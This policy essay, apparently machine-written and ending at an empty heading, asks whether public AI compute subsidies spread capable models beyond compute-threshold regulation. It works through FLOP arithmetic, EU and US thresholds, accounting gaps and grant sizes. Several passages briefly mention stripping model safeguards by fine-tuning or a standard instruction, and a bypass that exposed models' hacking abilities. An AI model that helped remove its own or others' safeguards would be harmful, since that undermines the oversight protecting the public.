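# Do public subsidies for efficient AI spread capable models beyond compute-based oversight?

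## The claim and the terms it uses

Many governments subsidise artificial intelligence (AI). Some pay for computing time that universities and small companies could not otherwise afford, and some fund research into chips, training methods and models that make AI cheaper for everyone. Governments also try to oversee AI, and much of that oversight is based on compute, the computing power a developer uses to train or run a model. Some laws place duties on a developer once a training run passes a set amount of compute, because the most capable models have tended to need the most. These two policies may conflict. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that as training gets cheaper, more people can reproduce what only the biggest spenders could do before. If subsidies speed this up, they may spread capable models to people whom regulators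 cannot see.

That worry is really four claims in a chain:

1. A subsidy lowers the cost of training or running an AI model.
2. Because of the lower cost, more people and organisations train or run a capable model.
3. Some of them do so unobserved.
4. All this happens sooner than it would have without the subsidy.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A publicly funded research project that finds nothing lowers nobody's costs. Costs can fall without bringing in anyone new, because large training runs also require talented researchers, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and cheaper chips don't supply them. Newcomers may all use a commercial service that keeps logs. And a subsidy may lower costs for people who go on to run a capable model unobserved, yet make no difference, because they would have had the same model just as soon without it.

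Whether the subsidy made things happen sooner is the hardest part of the claim to test. Budgets, prices, download counts and server logs could in principle help test the other steps. Testing the timing requires a comparison with what would have happened without the subsidy, which nobody can observe. Costs were falling anyway. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But that trend can't serve as a subsidy-free baseline, because public money has long paid for part of the research behind it.

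The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, faces the same difficulty with the release of downloadable models. It says that estimating a release's "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, is complex and depends on context. It also warns that small increases can add up over many releases even if each one looks acceptable. The same could be true of a series of subsidies that each bring a capability forward by a few weeks. The timing claim should therefore specify a length of time, since two weeks would call for a different policy from two years.

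### Training, inference and the counting of operations

An AI language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Most of them set how strongly one node in a network acts on another. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and the network computes an answer. An office PC is enough for inference with a small model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

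The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers and regulators often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The factor of six goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study of how language models improve with size. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about four more, for a total of about six.

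In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) calculates the training compute for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens as 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission gives the peak speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip, as 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that a training run achieves half the peak. At that speed, the run takes about 42,000 chip-hours, or two and a half weeks on 100 chips.

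The rule is approximate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives fuller counts for three of Meta's Llama 2 models, and they are 12 to 20% above the rule's estimates. That difference hardly matters when models differ by factors of ten or more, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. Counting the wrong parameters causes a larger error. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, and only those belong in the formula. Trinity Large, a model of this kind in *ÜberWeb* (2026), has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. For 17 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate about thirty times too high.

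By the same arithmetic, running a model takes far less compute than training it. *ÜberWeb* estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating a million tokens takes around 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a hundred-millionth of the training compute. Anyone who gets the finished weights avoids nearly all of that training compute, so the chain has to cover people who run models as well as people who train them.

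FLOP measure how much computation a training run uses, not how much it costs or how good the resulting model is. A cheaper chip lowers the cost of a training run without changing its FLOP count. A better training method can lower both the cost and the FLOP count of training a model of the same ability.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model's developer normally decides whether other people can get its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its provider's computers, and users can reach it only through the provider's service, such as a chat app or an interface for other software (an API). The research group Epoch AI, on its page *Open-weight models*, counts some downloadable models among the most powerful AI systems in the world. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but that term usually overstates how much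 has been released, because most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data and code.

For oversight, the main difference between closed and open-weight models is who handles the requests. The provider of a closed model receives every request, can refuse some, and can cut a user off. Someone who runs downloaded weights at home has no provider and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Release is also final, because a hosting site can take a file down but cannot reach the copies people have already saved. However, many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them and sells access, and that company does receive their requests.

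### Who might be watching

Three parties might observe someone who trains or runs a model: a regulator, a cloud company and a model provider.

A regulator sees mostly what AI companies report, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that these companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. A cloud company rents out computers, and has billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think it could probably use these to tell training from inference and work out how much compute a job consumed. It could not find out what data a customer trains on without access to the customer's own code and data. A model provider sees more than either because requests pass through its service. One firm can fill two of these roles. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* lists Google, Microsoft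 and Amazon among the companies that both develop and host models.

An unmonitored actor is a person or organisation that trains or runs a capable model without any of the three observing it. The term does not imply bad intent. It fits a particular use of AI better than it fits a person, because the same actor can be observed at some times and not at others.

*Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models* tested three open-weight models, Gemma 2, Mistral Nemo and Llama 3, on real outpatient cases from ear, nose and throat medicine. The models ran locally so that no patient data went to an outside company. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* cites data protection law as the reason for keeping such models behind a health service's firewall. Cloud companies and model providers can't see a clinic that works this way. A data protection authority can inspect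 it, but a regulator that looks for large training runs has no reason to know it exists. If the clinic moved the same model to a rented server, the cloud company would see the bill and the load on the machine, but not what the doctors typed. Data protection law therefore gives clinics a reason to leave the outside services where compute-based rules could most easily find them.

A start-up can run some of its AI work on its own hardware and send the rest to commercial providers. In *Create Your Own Work Stack*, Bazaz, Amjad and colleagues (2026) describe their own software firm of under 40 people, which was paying about $325 a month for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They first tried to replace these tools with open-weight models on their own hardware, but found the local models too slow or too weak for serious coding. So they kept the commercial tools for hard tasks and moved documents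 and project tickets to a local Gemma model, on a PC with one consumer graphics card. They roughly estimate that the local model could handle 27 to 36% of the firm's AI workload, with the rest still visible to Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff largely ignored the first version of the local system because it was a nuisance to set up, a problem that a compute subsidy would not have solved.

Criminals have these options and some illegal ones. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A group that runs an open model on its own machine escapes all three observers. A group that buys resold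 access to a closed model escapes less completely, because the model provider still receives its requests and can read them and close the account, though the account may well be in someone else's name.

The best evidence of how many unmonitored actors resemble the clinic and how many resemble the criminals is indirect. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, security researchers spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers that accepted outside connections and ran Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. They found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. About a third were hosted by the largest cloud companies and another third were on home and telecom networks, so a cloud company could observe the software on some machines but not on others. At least 201 of the machines, or roughly one in 870, carried a standard instruction that strips out a model's safeguards.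 The true number may be higher, because the scan could detect only instructions that a machine disclosed. The researchers also describe nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The data would miss careful hospitals and careful criminals alike, because neither leaves a machine open to strangers.

The evidence on motives supports the same conclusion. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a large online forum for people who run models at home, found that members want control, privacy and freedom from restrictions. They also care about cost. One member estimated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest commercial service. Some members resent the safety filters on closed models, but this hardly suggests crime. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* mentions Japanese hospitals that run models on internal servers to help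 with medical paperwork. It is fairly safe to infer from all this that most unmonitored actors are ordinary small organisations and hobbyists. This matters for policy because any measure that makes local AI more expensive or harder to get will mainly affect them.

### Grants of computing time and research that anyone can use

Subsidies also differ in how many users they reach. A compute grant is public money, credit or machine time that covers one recipient's use of computing power. If a government gives a university the 42,000 chip-hours for the training run worked out above, a second university that wants to do the same run needs another 42,000. The government also knows who received the grant, because the university had to apply.

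Efficiency research funding pays for hardware, methods or models that make AI cheaper for other people as well. Suppose the same government funds a method that halves the compute needed for a given performance, and the researchers publish it. The method saves 21,000 chip-hours on that run and can save as much on every similar run in any country, because anyone can read the paper without applying for permission. Large AI companies can also use the savings to build stronger models, so publication does not simply help small actors catch up.

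Publication matters more now that companies publish less. Pilz and colleagues contrast GPT-2, whose design and training OpenAI described in detail in 2019, with GPT-4, for which it disclosed almost no such details in 2023. A company's secret improvements spread only when they leak, when employees change jobs, or when someone else has the same idea. A public research programme that requires publication can bring into general use improvements that a company would have kept secret.

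The distinction between grants and research funding is not always clear. A grant recipient may use its machine time to train a model and then release the weights, so that anyone can download the model even though the machine time is used up. A publicly funded chip design, however, helps nobody until a manufacturer builds it. Judging how far a subsidy spreads therefore requires looking at both what the government paid for and what the recipient releases.

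## What compute-based oversight covers

As of December 2026, the European Union and California have laws in force that set thresholds for training compute, and New York's is due to take effect in January. The US federal government has dropped its own threshold. It relies on controls over chips and, since June 2026, over individual models.

### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A company that puts one on the EU market has to document it for the authorities and for firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The Act gives no exact size at which a model becomes general-purpose, so the European Commission set a compute threshold in its 2025 guidelines. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or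 speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that much compute.

The threshold of 10²³ FLOP is only a guide. The Act does not cover a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because it does one narrow job, but it does cover a model below 10²³ if its abilities are unusually broad. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation. Its earlier examples had included several models below 10²³ that academic and non-profit groups trained purely for research, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. Many university projects that run on compute grants probably have no obligations under these rules.

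The Act itself sets a second threshold, a hundred times higher. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notice, it must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain its method. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

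A provider can ask for an exception by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but promising good safeguards is not enough. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The standard for "most advanced" rises as leading models improve, so a provider could get an exception for a model that would have counted as dangerous a year earlier, even though a criminal could still do as much with it.

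Open-weight developers get a partial exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not write the technical documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, or if the licence forbids commercial use or requires special permission above a certain number of users.

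In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies that the Act can apply to models they keep in-house. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells, or in ways that affect people's rights.

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed duties for many high-risk AI systems, such as those on the Act's list of sensitive uses, until December 2027 or later. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, says the amendment did not roll back anything already in force.

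Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

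### Changing someone else's model

Many small organisations download a model and fine-tune it (train it further) rather than train one from scratch. Under the Commission's guidelines, such an organisation becomes a provider itself only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Few developers who modify a model will come close to using a third of its original training compute, the threshold for becoming a provider. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its threshold is about 5.7 × 10²³. A start-up that trained the model on another 100 million tokens would use about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. If the start-up cannot find or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or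 a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The start-up would still be far below both.

The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. It concedes that few changes currently meet the threshold and calls it "primarily forward-looking". Even an organisation that used more than a third of the original compute would only have to document its own changes and data, unless the original model posed systemic risk. It would then take on the full set of duties, including notification.

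A threshold set at a third of the original training compute is weak because a little more training can change a model a great deal. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that fine-tuning takes around 1% of the compute of the original run, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. An organisation could therefore make a model much more capable while staying well below the threshold. It could also remove the model's safeguards without a large training run.

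California considered a fixed limit instead. Its bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million to fine-tune one of the largest models (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). This limit, too, would have exempted developers making small modifications.

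### State and federal rules in the United States

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer whose models all fall below that threshold of operations has none of these duties, however capable the models are.

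New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on terms that brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 had a different scope. It exempted universities doing academic research, and it covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

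At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. Companies training models above it had to report their training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results to the government. A separate requirement covered owners of very large computing clusters, whether or not they trained models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

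In its last days, the Biden administration issued another federal rule with the same threshold. The rule put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and capped how much computing power most countries could import. It did not cover open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect, and did not replace it.

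Federal oversight has since become more direct. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department reportedly acted because a way around the models' safeguards had exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fable returned internationally on 1 July with tighter safeguards. A separate executive order in June set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. Officials can use such powers on a model of any size, but only if they know it exists, and little in the public record gives them reason to look at a small developer.

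### Chips and cloud computing

Chip export controls apply at an earlier stage. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it later extended the restrictions to countries that might pass these goods on. The exporter must obtain a licence. These controls limit who can assemble a large cluster abroad, but they do not produce a list of who trains models. A buyer in the United States needs no export licence. Renting chips remotely has also been a gap because, under the doctrine Woodward and Rogoyski describe, using an American software service from abroad had not generally counted as an export.

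Checks by cloud companies could help fill that gap. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reporting requirement. Cloud companies keep billing records for their own purposes, not to report to regulators. Even the proposed rule would not have covered domestic customers, people with their own hardware, or most people who only run a model.

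### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers would prefer to regulate models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure that reliably before a model exists. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best substitute available. Studies of scaling have found that models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Developers can calculate training compute easily and estimate it before training starts, and cloud companies can check it without reading the developer's code or data. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold usually makes the model less capable, which also reduces the risk.

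Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. The table converts the thresholds into hours on an H100 chip, assuming, as the Commission does, that training runs at half the chip's peak speed.

| Training compute | Where it applies | H100 chip-hours | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU, general-purpose models | 56,000 | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU, systemic risk | 5.6 million | 7.7 months |
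| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York | 56 million | 6.4 years |

A university with 1,000 such chips could pass the lowest figure in about three days. It would need most of a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and could not realistically reach 10²⁶. An ordinary compute grant will therefore rarely bring its recipient under the stricter rules.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute tracks risk poorly and that fixed thresholds may soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and that some trained with a lot may give little cause for concern. They therefore propose that regulators use a threshold as an "initial filter" to choose which models to examine, then set the developer's obligations based on the examination. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The EU rules largely follow this approach, since a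 provider that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to evaluate it and can contest the classification.

This is a good defence of thresholds as a way to find the largest developers. It is less helpful for the question of spread, because nobody evaluates a model below the threshold unless a regulator has some other reason to look at it. Rising efficiency makes capable models more likely to fall below the threshold, since developers can reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Heim and Koessler see this as a reason to lower thresholds over time, but they also give reasons to raise them. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small organisations, which are least able to handle the paperwork, and some models above it may prove harmless.

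### What the count leaves out

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which operations count. For the 10²⁵ figure, the Commission includes nearly everything a developer computes to make a model more capable before release. That covers the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material generated by another model). If a model generates 100 sample answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute used for all 100 counts. Operations at low numerical precision count the same as any others. For the 10²³ figure, the Commission counts only operations that directly update the model's parameters.

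Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run in which a language model learns to predict text. They reasoned that later training used too little compute to matter and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it. A 2025 essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI shows why this argument no longer holds up well. Pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers have since put much more compute into teaching models to reason through problems step by step, and the amount used for this grew roughly tenfold every three to five months.

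Adding that compute to the total does not fully solve the problem, because it can improve a model far more per FLOP. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built on it with less than 10% more compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so the 10% figure is an estimate, and o1-high also used more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

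Other contributions are not counted at all. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher". The essay gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. The Commission does not count the teacher's training, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the EU's systemic-risk threshold even if its teacher had taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If one company makes both models, the Commission might still treat them as one, because it regards a provider's later work on a model as part of the same life cycle. That reasoning does not apply to an outsider who trains a model on the teacher's answers.

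Rules differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. The EU counts this compute if the data stay private but not if they are public, because a developer may be unable to distinguish public synthetic text from other text. Biden's order did not count it in either case. According to the essay, some methods are hard to fit into any count. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tasks, tools and marking schemes.

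Reward models score a model's answers during training so that it can learn from the better ones. Training them may take a lot of compute, which the Commission also leaves out. According to the essay, OpenAI researchers credited such scoring systems for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

These omissions all concern training, but a model can also become more useful afterwards, when someone connects it to web search or coding tools or lets it compute for longer before answering. Anthropic's Claude Code gives Claude access to outside tools and databases, which makes it a much better programmer without further training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can make similar improvements long after its developer has counted the compute used to train it.

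The essay argues that compute thresholds are still useful because the strongest models will probably continue to come from the biggest spenders. That seems right, since leading developers will usually exceed 10²⁵ FLOP even on a narrow count. The compute that a narrow count leaves out matters more for the developers who follow them, because a follower can borrow from a stronger model and gain capability that its own compute total doesn't reflect.

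### A stricter way to count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would close many of these gaps by counting everything a developer spends on a project, including training a teacher model and trying out versions it later abandons. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. They argue that if the law accepts such accounts, developers will move as much work as possible into the categories that don't count.

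The proposal also includes separate thresholds for money and compute. Paying people to write training data is expensive but uses no compute, while generating it with a model is cheap but uses a lot, so a developer could shift between the two to stay below a single limit. Developers would submit itemised reports that an auditor could check, with reasonable estimates where exact numbers are unavailable. Work done only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, would not count toward the thresholds, so developers would have no reason to skip it to stay below them. Regulators would review the rules as often as every three months.

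These principles would work best against a large company that trains its own teacher model and reports only the compute used for the student. They would do much less about developers who build on other people's work, because Casper and colleagues exempt the compute behind any open model or dataset that a developer gets free from someone else. They do so because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind every public resource, and because the capability is already available to anyone who wants it. To keep developers from exempting their own compute by releasing a model or dataset first, they suggest still counting resources that the same developer released within the previous six months.

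A small developer that starts from another company's open-weight model would therefore report only the compute it added. If it instead trained on answers bought from a closed model, it would count the compute used to generate them, which might be a tiny fraction of the compute used to train that model. Including the closed model's whole training run would hardly be fair, and would count the same FLOP again for every developer who used the model.

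### Running a downloaded model

Even perfect accounting of training would not identify a person who downloads a finished model and runs it, because that person has trained nothing. The EU, California and New York thresholds put duties on the developer. Some of the EU duties continue after release. The developer must keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing the risks. But the duties do not include keeping a register of who has the weights.

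The EU's open-source exemption may discourage developers from checking who downloads their models. The Commission allows identity checks that are a reasonable safety measure and do not discriminate unfairly. But if a developer collects personal data for any purpose beyond security, the Commission treats the data as payment, and the exemption no longer applies. A developer who wants to avoid the paperwork therefore has good reason not to ask downloaders for any personal data.

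A government could not withdraw a downloaded model the way the Commerce Department withdrew Mythos and Fable. The department's order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled.

Some laws restrict how a model is used, regardless of its size. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, bans the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and extends to users who get around a model's safeguards. But a user who runs the model at home has nothing to report beforehand, so the authorities will usually learn of an offence only when someone finds the images.

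## Public grants of computing time

Recipients of compute grants are usually monitored when they start work, because they had to apply. Grants could still help spread capable models if they provide enough computing and the funder later loses track of the results.

### What the programmes pay for

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund refunds part of a company's cloud bill. It is open to companies with fewer than 500 employees that have revenue or have raised at least a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large investment from venture capitalists. The *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, the federal industry department, limited the first phase to projects whose compute cost between C$100,000 and C$5 million. The fund paid up to two-thirds of the cost if the data centre was in Canada and up to half if it was abroad. Companies could spend the money on training a model, fine-tuning someone else's,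 or running one for their customers. ISED could make a contribution repayable if a project was likely to bring little benefit to Canada.

Stan's *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (2026) reports that the government added C$700 million to the original C$300 million in November 2026. In the first phase, an American cloud company with a data centre in Canada counted as a Canadian provider. According to *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access* (2026), the fund will now pay up to 80% of costs if the provider is Canadian-owned and up to 50% otherwise. The first call on these terms is for health and life sciences.

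The fund has been slow to commit its money. The first call closed in July 2025, and the Government of Canada (2026) announced the first 44 projects, worth C$66 million, in May 2026. Another 45 companies in November brought the total to C$118 million, an average of about C$1.3 million each. The recipients include a video surveillance company, an online healthcare service and a company that makes AI for regulatory work.

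Britain mostly gives out machine time instead of money, through a programme called the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which contains a processor of the same generation as the H100. The national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), measures awards in GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip). First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours. Small companies can get 20,000 through a "Rapid Access" route. They must use these within three months and may ask for another 10,000 if they run out (UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). The largest competitive awards come from UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), which offered universities, companies and public bodies between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, from a total of 8 million.

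British companies cannot rely on public compute alone. In the open access call, chip-hours could make up at most 70% of a small company's project costs for early research, and 45% for work closer to a product. The company had to cover the remaining costs, such as salaries. If UKRI valued a chip-hour at US$2.50, a small company with 20,000 of them would need to spend at least US$21,000 of its own money for early research, or US$61,000 for work closer to a product.

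Start-ups that the government considers strategically important have a separate route. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes Sovereign AI, a £500 million public fund that works like a venture capital firm and offers up to a million chip-hours per start-up. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million chip-hours in its first three months. Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million in a year, even if every chip ran without a break. The government responded by doubling the total available to these start-ups.

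The UK government is also trying out cloud credits. Its *Cloud access call* (2026) planned to give about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each.

Singapore has set aside up to S$150 million for its Enterprise Compute Initiative, which is closer to a consulting programme than to a grant of computing time. Each company chooses Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle as its cloud provider, according to the *Factsheet* (2026) from DISG, the government office that runs the initiative. The provider supplies credits, tools and training, and Amazon's package starts at S$350,000. The government pays 70% of a consultant's bill, up to S$105,000. Applicants must have at least ten staff in Singapore, two of them technical, and must have built a custom AI system before. After about six months, each company should have a working first version of a product and a plan for using AI more widely.

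The European Union, India, the United States and China have similar programmes. The EU's AI Factories are centres built around public supercomputers, where start-ups and small companies can get free time for research and innovation. Under the 2025 rules, applicants could get up to 50,000 chip-hours by a fast route and more through a slower competition. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers and teachers time on government machines and on services donated by companies. India's government negotiates prices with private data centres and subsidises up to 40% of the bill. Several Chinese cities issue compute vouchers. Shenzhen announced in late 2024 that it would pay up to half of a company's training bill, or 60% for a start-up, to a maximum of 10 million yuan.

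### How much training a grant buys

In a real training run, an H100 might average 400 trillion operations per second, or 4 × 10¹⁴, somewhat below the half of peak speed that the European Commission assumes. For a Rapid Access award the calculation is:

4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour

1.44 × 10¹⁸ × 20,000 chip-hours ≈ 2.9 × 10²² FLOP

Canada's limit is in dollars, so the calculation also needs an exchange rate and a rental price. At US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar and US$2.50 per chip-hour, the largest project comes to:

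C$5 million × 0.72 = US$3.6 million

US$3.6 million ÷ US$2.50 = 1.44 million chip-hours

1.44 × 10¹⁸ × 1.44 million ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This covers the whole project, including the part the company funds. The table applies the same method to other awards, assuming each recipient uses all its hours on a single training run.

| Award | Chip-hours | Training compute | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
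| UK, first-time users | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.1% |
| UK, Rapid Access | 20,000 | 2.9 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| Canada, average project so far | 570,000 | 8 × 10²³ | 8% |
| UK, Sovereign AI maximum | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| UK, open access maximum | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| Canada, largest project | 1.44 million | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 21% |

The Canadian average assumes that the fund paid two-thirds of each bill, which would make the average project worth about C$2 million.

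A Rapid Access award would be enough to train a model with one billion parameters on 4.8 trillion tokens. That training run would fall well short of the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models. The larger awards could easily support training above the threshold, though the EU's duties would apply only if the recipient put a suitable model on the EU market. The largest British and Canadian awards could in principle provide enough computing time to train a model like Qwen3-8B, but developers use much of their time on experiments and failed runs, and Canadian companies can also use theirs to serve customers.

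None of the awards in the table reaches the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching it would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, or all of Isambard-AI for 53 days. Only the full 8 million hours of the open access call, given to a single project, would be enough.

These results depend on the price and the chip. If a Canadian company pays US$5 per chip-hour, it gets half as much computing. Newer chips increase the amount. Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, has a peak of about 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If it rents for US$5 an hour and a training run achieves 40% of the peak, C$5 million buys about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a little over US$2.30 an hour, the same C$5 million would buy 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed dollar limit therefore allows more training each time chips improve, and a future Canadian grant could bring a small company under rules that lawmakers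 wrote for the largest developers.

One Indian award is large enough, on paper, to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and reportedly allotted it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if Sarvam kept every chip busy with training. The models it has released seem to have used far less. The larger of the two it presented in early 2026 has 105 billion parameters but uses only about a tenth of them for each token. By the rule of thumb, training it with 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Trinity Large used. Sarvam is also about as visible as a developer can be, since the government selected it publicly and provided the chips.

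### What the same hours buy in fine-tuning

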